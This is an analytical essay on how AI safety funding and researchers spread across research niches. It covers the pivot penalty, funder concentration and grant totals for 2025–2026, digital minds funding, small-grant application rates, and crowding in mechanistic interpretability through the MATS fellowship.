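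This is good evidence that a call for work on a neglected topic mainly attracts people whose work was already close to it. Targeted calls may still be worthwhile, because Myers found that the scientists who responded to them tended to be more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost. The estimates also come from established biomedical scientists, for whom a single piece of equipment often costs more than $100,000. Many AI researchers can change topic without buying anything, so they should be cheaper to move, although they too would find some of their knowledge less useful.

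### The pivot penalty

Scientists may be right to resist moving to new topics. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Ryan Hill, Yian Yin, Carolyn Stein, Benjamin Jones and colleagues used millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers moved from their earlier work. For papers, they compared the journals each new paper cites with those the author had cited before. The further researchers moved, the less likely their new papers were to be among the most cited in their field. This pivot penalty appeared in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades.

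Researchers might change topic because their work is already going badly, so Hill and colleagues looked at events that pushed researchers out of an area or pulled them into one. The largest was COVID-19, which researchers from almost every discipline began to study within months. Papers on COVID-19 were cited unusually often, but among them, those whose authors had moved furthest from their earlier work did worse. A rush into an important new topic can therefore raise the average newcomer's citations even though many newcomers are poorly suited to it.

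An anonymous reviewer, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the working paper's data but thought that the paper under-explored the benefits of pivoting and that journals were an imperfect stand-in for fields. The penalty might also partly reflect timing, if work in a new area takes longer to be rewarded.

A move can be worthwhile even if it lowers a researcher's citation count. If she is half as productive after moving, but work in the new niche is worth ten times as much, she does five times as much good. The pivot penalty still makes a neglected niche less attractive than the formula S/x implies, because the formula assumes that each researcher is equally productive in every niche.

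Two other studies also suggest that specializing benefits researchers, at least early in a career. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that when researchers' specialization rose by one standard deviation, the impact of their papers rose by 25.7%, with smaller gains for more experienced researchers. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, the most productive scientists changed topic less than others in their first twelve years, but more than others later. These patterns could also arise because researchers who struggle early in their careers are more likely to switch topics.

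Machine learning, the field many AI safety researchers come from, is an exception. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) covers the period after 2013, when large neural networks replaced many older methods. Researchers who kept to their earlier topics published more papers but had less impact per paper, and this disadvantage grew gradually over the decade. When the technology changes this much, expertise in the old topics loses value, so researchers should lose less by moving and more by staying. Many researchers moving into a new area of AI could therefore be a sensible response to a change in S.

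The penalty may also be small for people who are just starting. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examined applications to doctoral programmes, where the overall acceptance rate was 15%. Applicants who changed field by the average amount were 0.8 percentage points less likely to be admitted, a relative drop of about 5%. Having a recommender in the new field seemed to remove much of the penalty, though this result was not statistically significant on the main measure.

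### Bunching on familiar problems

If switching topics is difficult and specializing is rewarded, a whole field can stay on the same few topics long after better ones become known. Biomedical researchers, for example, concentrate on a small minority of human genes, although the Human Genome Project published a nearly complete list in the early 2000s. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Thomas Stoeger and colleagues predicted fairly accurately how many papers there were on a gene from a small set of its chemical, physical and biological properties, together with what scientists knew about similar genes in laboratory animals.

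Many of these properties affect how easy a gene was to study with older techniques. They predicted how much attention a gene got much better than its importance for disease did. Career incentives probably reinforce the pattern, since junior researchers who worked on little-studied genes were about half as likely to go on to run their own laboratory. The study can't show that every ignored gene deserves more work. But anyone could have looked up which genes were neglected, and few researchers rushed to study them.

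Attention can lower the quality of work on popular problems. In *Race to the Bottom*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database includes objective measures of each structure's quality, which very few fields have. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's scientific potential from what was known beforehand. Proteins with more potential attracted more competing teams, who finished faster and produced lower-quality structures.

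This is the clearest evidence that competition for credit can harm a field in ways other than duplicating effort. To check whether promising proteins were simply harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Among them, the link between a protein's potential and poor-quality work was weaker. However, structural biologists usually know exactly what they are racing to find, while two teams in a young AI niche may be asking different questions.

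Some researchers may race for money rather than credit. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered a national sample of American academics hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths. Longer and larger grants made them less concerned with speed. If real grants have the same effect, funders could reduce rushed work in a popular niche without asking anyone to leave it.

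Crowding may also make it harder for new ideas to spread. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an immunologist's personal account, describes an analysis of 90 million papers in which Johan Chu and James Evans found that, as a field publishes more, each new paper is less likely to get attention and established ideas become harder to challenge. Most AI risk niches are far smaller than the fields where this effect is likely to matter.

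### How much a better allocation could add

In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) tried to estimate how much output science loses because money and time go to the wrong researchers. They used a survey that asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or less administrative work. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administration.

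Bertolotti and colleagues used the answers to infer how productive each professor expected to be, since someone who would pay a lot for research funding presumably believes she can do a lot with it. Within broad fields, a professor at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. In narrower comparisons, the ratio was still about 29.

More productive professors already got more funding and research time, but the model implied that the best allocation of the same total resources would raise scientific output by about 160%. Funders would have to raise research funding by about 40% to get the same increase without changing the allocation.

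Bertolotti and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds. The figures rest on hypothetical choices and on researchers' beliefs about themselves, and Camerer and Lovallo's entry game showed that people can badly misjudge their chances against rivals. If some professors are overconfident, following the model would give them money they couldn't use. The estimate also concerns which researchers get resources, so it doesn't show how much science would gain by moving people from crowded topics to neglected ones. But it suggests that choosing the right people within a niche could matter as much as choosing the niche.

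These studies provide at least as much evidence that scientists stay too long on established topics as that they rush into new ones. Both can happen in the same field because they involve different people. Established scientists mostly stay where their expertise is, so sudden funding has to attract people who have not yet specialized. The doubling of the NIH budget increased the number of postdocs much faster than the number of people who could give them permanent jobs. A niche widely called neglected may likewise attract many students, who can change direction easily, and still have too few experienced researchers to supervise them.

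## Grant records: how AI safety money has grown and where it is concentrated

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, more than doubled its giving to the field in one year, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). By comparison, the US Congress took five years to double the NIH budget. In September, Coefficient Giving expected to give more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

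These totals cover technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means recruiting, training and supporting people who work on AI risk. They count commitments, which may pay for several years of work. The largest AI safety grants that Coefficient Giving named for 2026 are:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend;
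- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab;
- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI.

Together they make up about 30% of the year's $1 billion. If Redwood and Epoch spend their combined $138 million in grants evenly over time, they will spend about $58 million a year, so spending in 2026 will grow more slowly than commitments.

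Some of the money will also go toward higher pay. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger budgets, partly to buy computing power and partly to offer higher salaries. The amount of work will therefore probably grow more slowly than the budgets, as it did in the government research that Goolsbee studied.

### Thirteen funders

Manifund is a platform where people propose projects in public and donors fund them. Its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders and how much each gave or expects to give. The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from the bulletin's November 1 update.

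| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

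Many of these figures are guesses. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but it had not published a list of them by November. Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, gave the $200 million target on a recruitment page it has since taken down. In July the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put Longview's 2026 giving at $350 million. Some money appears in two rows, for example when Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes small grants of its own. The figures leave out AI companies' own safety teams and most government funding.

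Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and about 54% of the expected 2026 total. The 2025 share uses Manifund's figure of $409 million, which adds up the public grant lists of two Coefficient Giving funds. Using Coefficient Giving's own narrower figure of $351 million lowers the share only to 69%. The 2026 share is less certain. It falls to 50% with July's estimate for Longview and rises to 62% if the OpenAI Foundation is excluded.

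Economists often measure concentration by squaring each participant's share and adding up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

1/H is the number of equal-sized funders that would make a field equally concentrated. For Manifund's list it is about 1.8 in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026. Even three may overstate the number of independent funders, because the same donors give through several of these channels. A married couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provides most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz is also giving $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new service that evaluates applications for several donors. Jaan Tallinn, the investor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, promised Lightcone Commons $10 million.

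Most of the growth has come from existing funders rather than a rush of new ones. About two thirds of the increase between the two columns comes from funders with a figure above zero for 2025. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* likewise reported that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly converted donors.

That may change soon. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, discussed the prospect with Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away 10% of these assets a year and 5% of the donations went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.85 billion more a year, as much as all thirteen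 funders together expect to give in 2026. Berger said he had basically no idea what would happen.

Oesterheld's advice to count future contributions would lower the value of any grant that new donors might duplicate. Coefficient Giving wants to build a larger field before the new money arrives, because organizations need time to hire and plan. Both can be right, since the prospect of new donors leaves less reason to make a grant that anyone could make in 2028 but more reason to train the people who would use the money.

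### What a dominant funder changes

The earlier examples had ten equal funders, each too small to overfill a niche alone. Suppose instead that one funder has $36 million (72%) of the same $50 million, and several small funders share the other $14 million. As before, niche A starts with $40 million, niche B starts with $4 million, and B's S is one fifth of A's. Earlier, when all the money went to B, the funders lost 45% of the attainable gain.

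| Large funder | Small funders | Attainable gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Judges B correctly and expects the others to choose it | All choose B | 0.3% |
| Judges B correctly but ignores the others | All choose B | 5% |
| Thinks B's S equals A's, ignores the others | All avoid B and choose A | 20% |
| Thinks B's S equals A's, ignores the others | All follow it into B | 45% |

A large funder that judges B correctly will spread its grants rather than crowd B, because its own money would visibly use up B's best opportunities. If the small funders then all rush into B, the damage is limited. But if the large funder misjudges B, it can by itself do most of the damage that funders copying one another would do. The small funders can then halve the loss by going elsewhere, but only if they don't treat the large funder's choice as evidence that B is good.

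Small AI safety funders mostly say they look for work that Coefficient Giving doesn't fund. Manifund describes Astralis as funding neglected work, with a focus on Asia and Europe, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund as moving fast to fill time-sensitive gaps. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the founders of a new grants platform offered $5,000 to $50,000 for projects too small for the big funders. These are stated intentions and may not match the grants actually made, since a funder that always followed Coefficient Giving would be unlikely to say so.

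The funders are also connected through their staff and advisers. The head of the Transformative AI Fund, one of the five smaller funders, evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons. The founder of the Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences, another of the five, on its AI safety programme. The former head of that programme now works for the OpenAI Foundation. People who know one another's plans are less likely to fund the same project by accident. They may also come to share opinions, which would make the smaller funders less useful as a check on the large one.

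### Digital minds

Research on digital minds is the study of whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally. It is a small niche with an unusually clear record of funders entering and leaving, and the largest early change was a funder leaving.

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, decided to stop funding several small areas that together received less than 5% of its annual grants. It said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had wanted to explore the moral standing of digital minds, but according to *An update from Good Ventures*, the foundation did not plan to fund this work.

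The departure also affected organizations that had other supporters. A member of Rethink Priorities, a research organization, wrote in reply to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* that it had probably lost significant funding for work on digital sentience, but called this estimate speculative. The organization had raised some replacement money but had no long-term commitments.

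Discussing the decision in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz said he hoped a more diverse group of funders would support everything, and thought his foundation's role as sole funder was getting in the way. Oliver Habryka, who now runs Lightcone Commons, complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from building ways for other donors to give. Moskovitz accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time lost. On this account, concentration partly sustained itself, because a dominant funder can unintentionally make a field less attractive to others.

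In May 2025, Longview, Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by Jed McCaleb, jointly offered funding for work on AI consciousness and moral status through research fellowships, support for people changing careers, and grants for applied projects. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025* calls this the first large-scale funding call devoted to the subject. In *Digital Sentience Funding Opportunities*, Zach Freitas-Groff of Longview wrote that only a few dozen people worked on these questions full-time. He was an economist with no background in philosophy or computer science and had taken up the work because of its "importance and stark neglectedness".

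Here a grantmaker names the label as one of his reasons for entering. Until recently, he had thought there was little anyone could usefully do about digital minds beyond philosophy. By 2025, scientists were taking near-term AI sentience more seriously, and Anthropic had spent 22 of the 123 pages of its report on the Claude 4 models on whether they might have moral standing. In terms of the formula, he thought x was low and S had risen. We can't tell from his account whether either belief alone would have been enough.

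The three funders still had projects left to support after the call closed. Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund* then advertised about $2.5 million of vetted opportunities that lacked money. It also named talent as its main bottleneck. Both can be true, because a niche can lack money for the people it has and still need more people. Longview was asking donors for money on the same page, so it had a reason to present the unfunded projects favourably.

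Good Ventures became willing to support work on digital minds again in October 2025. Longview made another funding call in 2026, with a July deadline. Longview's *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026) described narrower questions as "especially neglected", such as what AI systems might prefer and whether they could experience anything as good or bad. Longview thought these had received far less attention than whether AI systems are conscious. A funder that updates its list like this helps newcomers avoid last year's gap, but it also directs them all to a new, smaller one at the same time.

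It is hard to measure how crowded research on digital minds has become. Longview's 2026 announcement has no new headcount, and Manifund found that Longview publishes a figure for only one of its individual funds, the Frontier AI Fund. The Astera Institute, which took over the Navigation Fund's part in the research fellowships, plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade on how the brain produces conscious experience and intelligence. Counting that work as research on digital minds would make the niche one of the richest in AI safety, although a few million dollars would have funded every project Longview had approved but couldn't pay for.

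The grant records contain little sign of herding among funders. Three funders entered at once, but through one joint call, so each knew what the others were doing. The biggest swings in available funding probably came from Good Ventures, which left and then returned for its own reasons.

### A grant that grew a thousandfold

In August 2023, four people with budgets from Manifund to spend at their own discretion gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research organization that later merged with Resolution. Resolution's later $160 million grant was more than 1,100 times as large. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) presents the Timaeus grant as evidence that small early grants work.

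Coefficient Giving had nearly three years to look at Timaeus's work before it approved the larger grant, which gave it a chance to learn whether the first funders had been right. The sequence resembles a cascade, since one large funder followed four small ones, but people in a cascade see only earlier choices. Manifund chose the example for a fundraising appeal, so it doesn't show how often such grants fail.

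### Hundreds of applications for a few awards

Two calls for grant applications in 2026 attracted far more applicants than they could fund. The Corrigibility Research Fund ran the smaller one, for research on corrigibility, which means an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. Max Harms, the fund's only manager, reports in *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* that more than 100 people asked for about $2.5 million and that he gave eight of them a total of $132,000. The larger call, run by grantmaking.ai with $1 million from one donor, funded 33 of 581 applications.

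| Call | Applications | Funded | Share funded | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility Research Fund | over 100 | 8 | under 8% | $16,500 |
| grantmaking.ai | 581 | 33 | 5.7% | $30,300 |

A low success rate shows only that applicants asked for much more money than was available. This could happen whether most of the proposals were excellent or hopeless, so the rate does not establish that hundreds of good projects went unfunded.

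Reviewers' opinions are better evidence of a funding shortage than the number of applications. At grantmaking.ai, reviewers endorsed 91 applications, or 16%, and screened out 143. If the rest of the 91 had cost the same on average as the 33 that received awards, funding them all would have taken about $2.8 million instead of $1 million. That is a real shortage of money for small projects, but less than a sixth of what the number of applications suggests. An endorsement also means only that a reviewer liked a project, not that it would beat a funder's next-best grant. Harms likewise thought many more of his applicants deserved funding, but he wrote in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* that he had never made grants before.

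Applications are also easy to send and to count twice. BlueDot estimates that its form for grants of up to $20,000 takes about 15 minutes. Harms advised many of the people he turned down to apply to Lightcone Commons, which also imports applications from grantmaking.ai and Manifund. If 200 people each apply to five calls with 20 awards apiece, each call has a success rate of 10%, although there are enough awards for half of the applicants.

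Better-funded calls can be just as selective. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 applications for the first round of a £27 million alignment research programme and funded 60, or about 7%. It funded most of the 101 proposals that reached the full application stage.

Small grants became scarce because the Long-Term Future Fund wound down. It used to make 100 to 200 grants a year in AI safety and related fields, worth $5–6 million altogether. In 2025, while total giving was growing rapidly, it made 20, worth $1.2 million, and it closed in August 2026. Coefficient Giving was not an obvious replacement, because its average listed grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million and it says staff time is the main limit on its work.

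Several new funders started in 2026, including Grantmaking.ai, the Corrigibility Research Fund, the Transformative AI Fund and a German fund for individuals and young organizations. Grantmaking.ai argued, as quoted in *Find Funding Fast*, that small grants were getting the least attention from existing funders. BlueDot grew fastest, and by November 1 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them in 2026 and some for biosecurity. In October it was giving at a rate of very roughly $20 million a year, several times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave in a normal year.

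This is the closest thing in the grant records to many funders rushing to fill the same gap. They may still have been right to do so, since two of the calls rejected more than 90% of applicants. But anyone who starts another small-grants fund in 2027 because of those rejection rates will be relying on figures that predate most of BlueDot's expansion.

### Applying the four tests

The largest increase came in 2026, when giving roughly tripled. Coefficient Giving attributes its faster growth mainly to forecasts that transformative AI might arrive sooner, and to the donations it expects later. AI safety was neglected by Coefficient Giving's standards long before 2025, so neglectedness alone can't explain the increase.

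Calling a problem neglected probably affects where money goes more than how much is given. Berger told Smith that one reason Coefficient Giving doesn't spend more on the health of American democracy is that the problem is less neglected. Astralis and Longview also describe their choices in terms of neglectedness. But these are funders' own explanations, and the grant records can't show what they would have funded without the label. Myers's study of the NIH's targeted calls comes closest to measuring the label's effect, but it can't separate that from the effect of the money on offer.

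A better study would take a dated list of neglected niches and compare the money that later reached them with the money that reached similar niches that narrowly missed the list. Current data would make this difficult. *Announcing Trace* introduced Trace, Manifund's public database of AI safety grants, in August 2026. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the database's subject labels and that some may be wrong. Trace also includes guesses for funders that don't publish their grants. Only 9% of the estimated $47 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund appears as individual grants.

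Funders take one another's giving into account, but they have poor information. Berger says Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation share information with each other. Even the organizers of a funding round can badly misjudge its size. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14–28 million, but it recommended $63 million. The round's Freedom Track accounted for $31 million of that, against an estimate of $2–4 million. Lightcone Commons expected $15–25 million for its first round and now expects about $45 million. The original estimates for the two rounds totaled $29–53 million, about a quarter to a half of the $108 million they are now expected to provide.

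Public grant lists are also slow to update. In mid-October, Coefficient Giving's two AI-related funds listed about $287 million in grants for 2026, though Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion that year. The list did not include the $160 million for Resolution, announced in July, or the latest grant to Redwood. A small funder using that list would, like the hipsters in Touboul's model, be reacting to the field as it was some months earlier.

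These records don't show how the value of the latest grants compares with what the money could have done elsewhere, so they leave the third test open. The approved but unfunded digital minds projects and the 58 or more projects that grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed without funding suggest that small projects, at least, still had uses for more money. Coefficient Giving also says that it is finding many opportunities it is excited about and still turns down good proposals. However, it is judging its own grants and has announced plans to keep growing.

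It is too early to apply the fourth test because most of the extra money was granted less than a year ago. Redwood's grant lasts two years and Epoch's lasts three, so if Coefficient Giving has overfunded either area, the excess could last until 2028 or 2029.

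## Applicant and publication records: the case of interpretability

If the label "neglected" causes crowding, the crowding should appear first among applicants. Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations, is a good place to check. The field grew from a handful of researchers in about 2020 to a couple of hundred by 2025. By then, one of the people who had done most to build it was advising newcomers without a strong preference to work on something else.

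### From a handful of people to hundreds

Researchers can read all of the billions of numbers in a neural network and follow every step of the arithmetic, but they mostly don't know what the numbers mean. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that he had found this depressing until he saw the work of Chris Olah, later his manager at Anthropic. Olah had found parts of image models that responded to curves, or to pictures connected with Donald Trump. Nanda then analyzed a small network that did modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock) and found that it used an elegant method based on Fourier transforms. He hoped that researchers might one day explain everything important in a model this way.

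In February 2023, the podcast AXRP (2023) introduced Nanda as an independent researcher producing resources to help build the field. By July 2025, the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours. Nanda estimated a couple of hundred. Both figures are rough, and the total depends on how many academics and company researchers one includes.

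If "a handful" means five and the field now has 200 people, the formula S/x implies that the next researcher adds a fortieth of what a newcomer added in 2020. With a square root in place of the logarithm, the fraction is about a sixth. But S has probably risen too, because the early work was on image models, whereas AI companies now want to know whether a language model has a hidden goal or is helping someone make a weapon. So fortyfold growth doesn't show that the field is crowded.

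Conference records also show a lot of interest. The previous workshop on mechanistic interpretability, in 2025, attracted over 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the 2026 meeting of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Nanda put the whole field at a couple of hundred people that year, so many of the attendees were probably students or people who mainly worked on something else.

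Machine learning as a whole was also growing quickly. ICML (2026) reports 247 workshop proposals for 2026, compared with about 150 the year before. Submission counts for the interpretability workshop would also be a poor measure of new work. The organizers' newsletter, Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, invites papers already accepted by the main conference or under review elsewhere, so one piece of research can appear in several counts.

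### Competition for training places

Many people enter AI safety research through MATS, a fellowship in which newcomers spend about ten weeks working under an experienced researcher. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, 15% in winter 2023–24 and 4.3% in summer 2025. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 (roughly 5.5%) received offers, according to MATS (2026), an analysis of the programme's selection data.

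Some of the fall reflects half-hearted applications. In summer 2025, about 7% of those who completed every stage got a place. The figures cover all of MATS's subjects, including policy and computing infrastructure, so they don't show how many interpretability applicants MATS rejected. But interpretability was the most popular research interest among 1,331 people who had applied by 2024 for that summer's programme or the next one.

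Low acceptance rates don't prove that interpretability is talent-saturated, because it is hard to tell how many rejected applicants were qualified. MATS found that application information explained only about 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Selection is therefore quite unreliable, and some rejected applicants would probably have done as well as those admitted. Applications could be more predictive across the whole applicant pool, because MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted, who resemble one another more than applicants in general do.

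A lack of willing supervisors only partly explains the shortage of places. MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. It chooses mentors for their experience and the quality of their research plans, so many of those it turned away may not have been suitable. In winter 2023–24, it also lacked the money to admit as many scholars as its mentors wanted. More money would have paid for more places, but nearly all the mentors said that taking on another scholar would slow their own research.

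### What MATS did about it

MATS's organizers saw early on that interpretability was taking a large share of their places. In early 2024, they planned to change the mix of research for the following summer.

| Research area | Winter 2023–24 | Planned for summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 35% |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 27% |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | 18% | 17% |

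Interpretability here includes more than mechanistic interpretability, which featured in 37% of the scholars' final talks that winter. Oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Researchers in AI control, a newer area, look for ways to prevent a system from causing harm even if it is trying to.

MATS planned to increase the share of oversight and control by ten percentage points, taking nine from interpretability and one from evaluations. It had about 60 scholars when there were roughly 500 technical AI safety researchers, and it worried that supporting too many mentors with similar interests would unintentionally steer the whole field. It also considered whether a mentor could already recruit through universities or other channels, in which case MATS would add less. An organization that asks these questions is allowing for what others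 will do, so it isn't herding even if it still trains many interpretability researchers.

A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer people. In winter 2023–24, 44% of 63 scholars would be about 28 people, and 35% of any cohort larger than 80 would be more than that. An informal count found about 8 mechanistic interpretability mentors out of 23 that winter and 11 out of 39 in summer 2024, so their number rose while their share fell. MATS reports that the summer programme had at least four governance mentors. One scholar from that programme later helped found Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

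MATS picks its mentors first and chooses scholars to suit them, so the research mix depends heavily on which senior people want to teach and how many scholars each will take. Nanda took ten of the 63 scholars in winter 2023–24, and by July 2025 he had supervised about 50 people. If an AI control researcher had been equally keen on teaching, the mix might have looked quite different even if applicants had wanted the same things.

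### Why newcomers choose it

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that anyone trying to allocate people efficiently should expect mechanistic interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed". He called it a "nerd snipe", meaning an absorbing puzzle that clever people find hard to leave alone. It also has better teaching material than newer areas, and a beginner can start with a free online notebook and very little computing power. Wiblin lists these reasons in his written summary of the interview and, in the heading above them, calls the field "probably too popular relative to other alignment research".

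Wiblin was not sure that the subject itself explained the difference, since AI control also poses exciting problems. Nanda replied that most AI safety researchers are bad at marketing. He and several other interpretability researchers have worked at presenting their results well, and interpretability produces unusually striking demonstrations. One was Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot that researchers had altered so that it kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. People who saw it on social media seldom asked whether a simple written instruction would have had much the same effect. Nanda thinks some of this publicity is good, because it attracts people who would not otherwise work on safety.

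Interpretability researchers also did much of the field's set-up work early. A newcomer can work through coding tutorials, repeat a published experiment and try a small extension, often within a few weeks. Each person who writes a tutorial or becomes a mentor makes it easier for the next person to enter. These are the increasing returns that saulius found missing in neglected animal causes, and they can keep drawing people into interpretability even after an additional researcher would add more elsewhere.

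Being early can also help a career. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that when he joined, there was a lot of excitement about interpretability "but it was tiny", and that people who join a fast-growing field can become some of its most experienced members extremely quickly. Someone who wants to become senior this way also needs a small field, but one that will soon have many junior people. Feng's second justification for the neglectedness rule, by contrast, was that a neglected area is unlikely to attract others later.

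### Neglected compared with what

Nanda's reasons do not include people having heard that interpretability was neglected. His explanation could be incomplete, since people who chose the field for that reason may not have told him. But he has supervised many entrants, and his account fits the timing, because the growth followed striking results and new teaching material.

In September 2025, two months after the interview, Nanda himself told newcomers that 99% of machine-learning researchers neglected interpretability. He thinks AI safety is so important that a much larger share of all AI researchers should work on it, including on interpretability. But he believes too many newcomers to safety research choose interpretability over other kinds.

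Both claims can be true, but they suit different readers. A machine-learning engineer deciding whether to leave online advertising should compare interpretability with advertising, while a student who has already decided to work on AI safety should compare it with control or oversight. If the student reads that interpretability is neglected and doesn't notice that the comparison is with all of machine learning, she may join the area that already has the most applicants. The claim she read is true, and updating the figures wouldn't help, because 200 people is still a tiny fraction of machine learning.

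Nanda also thinks many people in AI safety get "too caught up" in neglectedness and assume researchers can move between areas more easily than they can. He expects he would be much less effective in another area, because he likes problems where experiments give quick results. Suppose control matters as much as interpretability and has a quarter of the people. Under the logarithmic curve, someone equally good at both would do four times as much good in control, but someone five times as productive in interpretability would do more good by staying there.

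Wiblin doubted that many 20-year-olds are much better suited to one kind of AI safety research than another. Nanda admitted that he had no experimental evidence, but thought that fit matters most for the very best researchers, whose strengths are often specific. Selection data from MATS give his view some support. When choosing fellows, mentors on interpretability projects weigh mathematics and research skills heavily, while those on control and oversight projects look more for software engineering and the ability to work with others. These data show what mentors want, but they don't show who does well. MATS found that one coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards.

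For most applicants, then, fit is a weaker reason to choose interpretability than it is for Nanda. He advises people to try several areas and apply widely, and says anyone who is indifferent between them should probably choose a more neglected one. He has told some people that another opportunity would be better for them. He heads an interpretability team and recruits through MATS, so he would benefit from more applicants. His view that the field gets too many therefore deserves more weight than the same opinion from someone in a competing area.

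### Looking where the light is

Newcomers may choose interpretability because they can make progress in it, whether or not the progress matters much. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the researcher John Wentworth argues that most of the field behaves like the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He thinks this happens mainly because researchers with something to show for their work stay in the field and get funding.

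In his example, two beginners enter the field. Alice works on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, which is a very hard problem. After a few months, she correctly concludes that she has made no progress and moves to another subject. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge who is right. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Funders can see Bob's results, but they can't easily tell whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely.

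This process can have a large effect even if newcomers have no preference for easy problems. Suppose that every year 50 people start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one, and that 20% of those on the hard problem stay for another year, compared with 80% of those on the easy one. Eventually about 63 people will be working on the hard problem and 250 on the easy one. The easy problem will then have 80% of the researchers, even though nobody has copied anyone or acted on a label.

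Wentworth doesn't single out interpretability, but his explanation fits a field with quick experiments and low costs. Nanda also said that researchers in young fields tend to favour projects where they expect to make progress. But many MATS applicants already wanted to do interpretability before they had succeeded or failed at it, so differences in who stays can't be the whole explanation.

Wentworth's second explanation does cover newcomers. He thinks they glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to start, turn to something easier and then find a justification. This is difficult to test, because he treats whatever reasons they give as rationalizations. He also assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong things, though he accepts that under his first explanation the easy problems could be the right ones.

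He blames recruitment through effective altruism clubs at universities, which he says attract fairly typical science and engineering students. He thinks progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the technical skill of someone with a physics PhD. If he is right, publishing a better list of neglected areas would do little good. Students might follow the list to a hard problem, but most would soon leave it, and the area would look neglected again the following year.

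### A surplus of researchers

Some critics of MATS think too many people in the field are training for one kind of job. The employers with the most money want machine-learning researchers, these jobs are well paid and prestigious, and MATS measures its success partly by where its fellows go. The critics argue that this pressures MATS to produce people who can carry out experiments, while AI safety organizations are short of people who can lead or decide what is worth doing.

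MATS's organizers largely accept the description but regard it as a strength. Their mentors increasingly ask for people who are good at carrying out research. One organizer says even most of the technical mentors a leading critic admires seem to think fellows can learn strategy on the job. The organizers also expect demand to shift towards people who can manage others or develop new ideas as AI systems take over more routine experiments.

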